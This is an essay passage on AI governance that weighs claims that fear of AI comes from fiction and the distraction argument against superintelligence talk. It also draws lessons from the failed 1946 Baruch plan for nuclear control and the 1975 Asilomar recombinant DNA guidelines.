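Some American legal scholars attribute fears of AI to film and television, which for decades have shown computers and robots that rebel and kill. They cite social science suggesting that such stories make audiences think worse of AI, and argue that legislators should allow for this distortion before acting on demands for a pause or a licensing system. They add that a moratorium may be hard to lift, because people tend to stick with whatever arrangement is in place, and that licences may hold back new companies and ideas.

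Philosophers have made similar claims. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) holds that fiction fundamentally shapes what people expect of AI, and counts the fear that AI will wipe out humanity among the overestimated risks. But either side can offer a psychological explanation for why the other would be mistaken without showing that it is. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes two speakers who attributed the fear to culture and six who thought people were complacent, partly because no catastrophe had happened yet.

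The physicist Leo Szilard is the best counterexample. In 1932 he read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's cities. The following year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and he later tried to persuade other physicists to keep their results secret. By his own account, the novel was on his mind. A sceptic in 1935 could have said correctly that Szilard's fear came from science fiction, but that would not have been evidence about whether the bomb would work.

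The origin of a fear matters if a story is the only reason for it. If people would have feared AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear is not evidence of danger, and legislators should ask for better reasons for concern. Wiener's bottle factory and the 2026 incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI provide better reasons, because they would support the same conclusion even if no one had ever made a film about robots.

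Discounting fears of AI because of their roots in fiction would also mean discounting the hopes. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of a book by Adam Becker, traces Silicon Valley's promises of endless life and limitless wealth to science fiction, and compares them with the promises alchemists made to Renaissance kings. Farrell writes that prominent officials under President Biden expected AI to begin improving itself soon, and that this was the main reason they denied China the most advanced chips. His evidence is private conversations, and the officials also had military reasons. But if he is even partly right, the stories helped to justify a race as well as calls for a pause.

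The practical objections to moratoria and licences don't depend on any argument about films, and the historical record on them is mixed. Britain's red flag rules stayed in force after they had lost their purpose, while the licensing of American steamboat engineers was part of a reform that probably saved many lives. The biologists who paused some of their experiments in 1974 resumed them within a year.

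### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

Another objection is that some people benefit from the fear. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in 2025 that all-powerful general AI is a myth that distracts governments from the particular uses of AI they could regulate. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, has questioned the motives of people who invest heavily in AI and then warn that it may destroy the world.

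Radanliev gives a philosophical basis for this. He separates moral agency, which requires understanding one's actions and being answerable for them, from delegated agency, in which a system acts within limits that people have set. He argues that AI systems have only delegated agency, so responsibility always stays with whoever designed or deployed them. In his view, the ethical danger comes from people shedding that responsibility, and the machine's autonomy is a distraction.

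Radanliev is right about who should answer for the damage, but that doesn't make the machine's behaviour a side issue. A dog's owner is responsible if it bites someone, and so needs to know how it behaves and have a lead that holds. Radanliev's historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. He reports that artificial beings throughout history share certain features, including an explicit means of override. But he chose a handful of cases, including the golem and the bronze giant Talos, and set aside the two best-known examples of made beings that nobody could switch off, Frankenstein's creature and Čapek's robots, as belonging to a later tradition.

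Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from newspaper articles and blog posts so that they could test each step. In their version, talk of extinction distracts people from present harm because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, allows companies to turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet.

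They accept that investment soared. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry, and they found no evidence that the worry attracted investment. More investment could in any case also pay for work on present problems. They also point out that the executives who signed the 2023 statement were joined by academics, politicians and campaigners with nothing to sell.

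One author works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is a reply from one side of the debate. It shows that the critics have not proved their case, but they may still be right, because hardly anyone has studied what officials spend time and money on. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi measured what the public worries about. Counting hearings, staff and research grants for each kind of risk before and after 2023 would test the claim directly.

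The reply is weaker against the worry about executives than against the rest. Farrell notes that the companies have a near monopoly on data about what the newest systems can do. This gives them influence whichever danger is being discussed, so people who fear superintelligence and people who fear biased hiring software both have reason to want outsiders to examine the systems.

### The plan to give up the bomb

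In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them over. President Truman's representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

Baruch started from a plan that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants had drawn up that spring. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the consultants thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own all the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries would be left with power stations and peaceful research. The authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country would be left helpless if the agreement collapsed.

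Baruch made the offer tougher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them, and he wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, the veto would stay, and each state would punish its own offenders. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it.

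Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would not have saved it. Whoever moved first took the greater risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the state of its research and the size of its uranium deposits, and that Baruch was asking to see both before the Americans gave up anything. Inspection posed a similar problem, because the access needed to reassure the Americans would have frightened the Soviets.

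Many American officials did not much want the plan to succeed. They valued the bomb as a defence for Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the skill to use poor ore. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The superpowers had fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

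Baruch insisted on abolishing the veto. His critics thought this was worthless because, if a country broke the treaty and started making bombs, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council's rules.

People now draw opposite lessons from this failure. *Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites it as proof that states resist giving up sovereignty even when they should, and calls for agreements that make giving it up easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, and points to the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency that followed in 1957. One failed negotiation is too little evidence to decide between them, since a single shock, such as a different president, might have changed the course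 of events, as Zaidi and Dafoe admit.

The analogy between nuclear weapons and AI is weak in several ways. Governments owned the early nuclear industry, whereas private companies build AI and sell it worldwide. Photographs of Hiroshima had shown the public what nuclear weapons could do, but there are no comparable images for AI. A country that can survive a surprise attack and still destroy its enemy gains little from more warheads, while there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because they are physical objects that few factories can make. However, they don't emit radiation that inspectors can detect, and anyone who steals a trained model can copy it.

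*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw on nuclear history and argues that such differences don't spoil the comparison. Researchers also use it to find out what will not work, and to make bold proposals respectable. It does support bold proposals, because an American government once seriously offered to surrender its most powerful weapon, which shows that such an offer is possible. Using it to rule plans out needs more care. Anyone who says that a plan like Baruch's would fail for AI has to know which of its many faults made it fail, and that the new plan would have the same fault.

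### The biologists at Asilomar

Genetic engineering offers a happier precedent, which began in a summer course in 1971. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told the class that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was appalled because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. He contacted Berg and insisted that the work stop, and Mertz gave up the experiment.

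In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked their colleagues to pause two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one added genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to DNA that copies itself, and the other joined such DNA to DNA from animal viruses. Scientists everywhere complied. The following February they met at Asilomar, with lawyers, officials and reporters present, to decide what to do next.

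The scientists at Asilomar agreed to resume their work under rules. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and matched them to the estimated risk. Researchers had to wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at the lowest level, and to work behind air locks and shower on the way out at the highest. For riskier work they also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. The scientists put off a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous germs, and expected to revise the rules as they learned more. American guidelines based on these rules followed in July 1976.

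Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, gives several reasons why the agreement held. The people who raised the alarm were the ones who wanted to do the experiments, so the public trusted them. They acted before opposing camps had formed, and they knew that if they failed, others would write the rules. Many of them also depended on government grants that officials could withdraw.

Berg also recalls that visions of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's story of a deadly microbe from space, fanned public fear. This is firsthand testimony, but about the public's mood. The pause itself originated in Pollack's objection, which concerned a particular virus in a particular bacterium.

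Researchers followed the rules less strictly once there was money to be made. Yi notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and that researchers in San Francisco broke the guidelines in the race to clone the gene for insulin. The meeting also left out biological weapons, and no rule made there would have restrained the Soviet weapons programme. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, regrets the absence of Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons.

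*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Asilomar as proof that careful controls need not hold back research, since decades of work followed without a documented harm to public health. The record supports that claim, but it can't show that the controls prevented any harm, because Berg himself says most scientists now think the experiments were safe all along. As with Y2K, no disaster followed, and there is no way to observe what would have happened without the precautions.

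Some people hope to repeat Asilomar for AI, but the pause that preceded it in 1974 was narrower than the one the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. The biologists named two kinds of experiment and stopped doing them. The 2023 letter asked companies to halt a whole line of work, and these companies had investors and rivals, as few of the biologists did in 1974. Berg doubted that the method would work even for later disputes in biology, where money and settled convictions were already involved. When scientists and others marked Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, they produced 27 separate appeals, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

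Matching containment to risk applies to AI better than the pause does, and OpenAI's decision to train its most advanced models without live internet access is a step in that direction. But AI developers have no equivalent of the weakened bacteria. A biologist could give a microbe a defect that would kill it outside the laboratory, then test whether it died. Nobody has yet found a way to build a model that is useful on a company's own computers but reliably stops working when someone copies it elsewhere.
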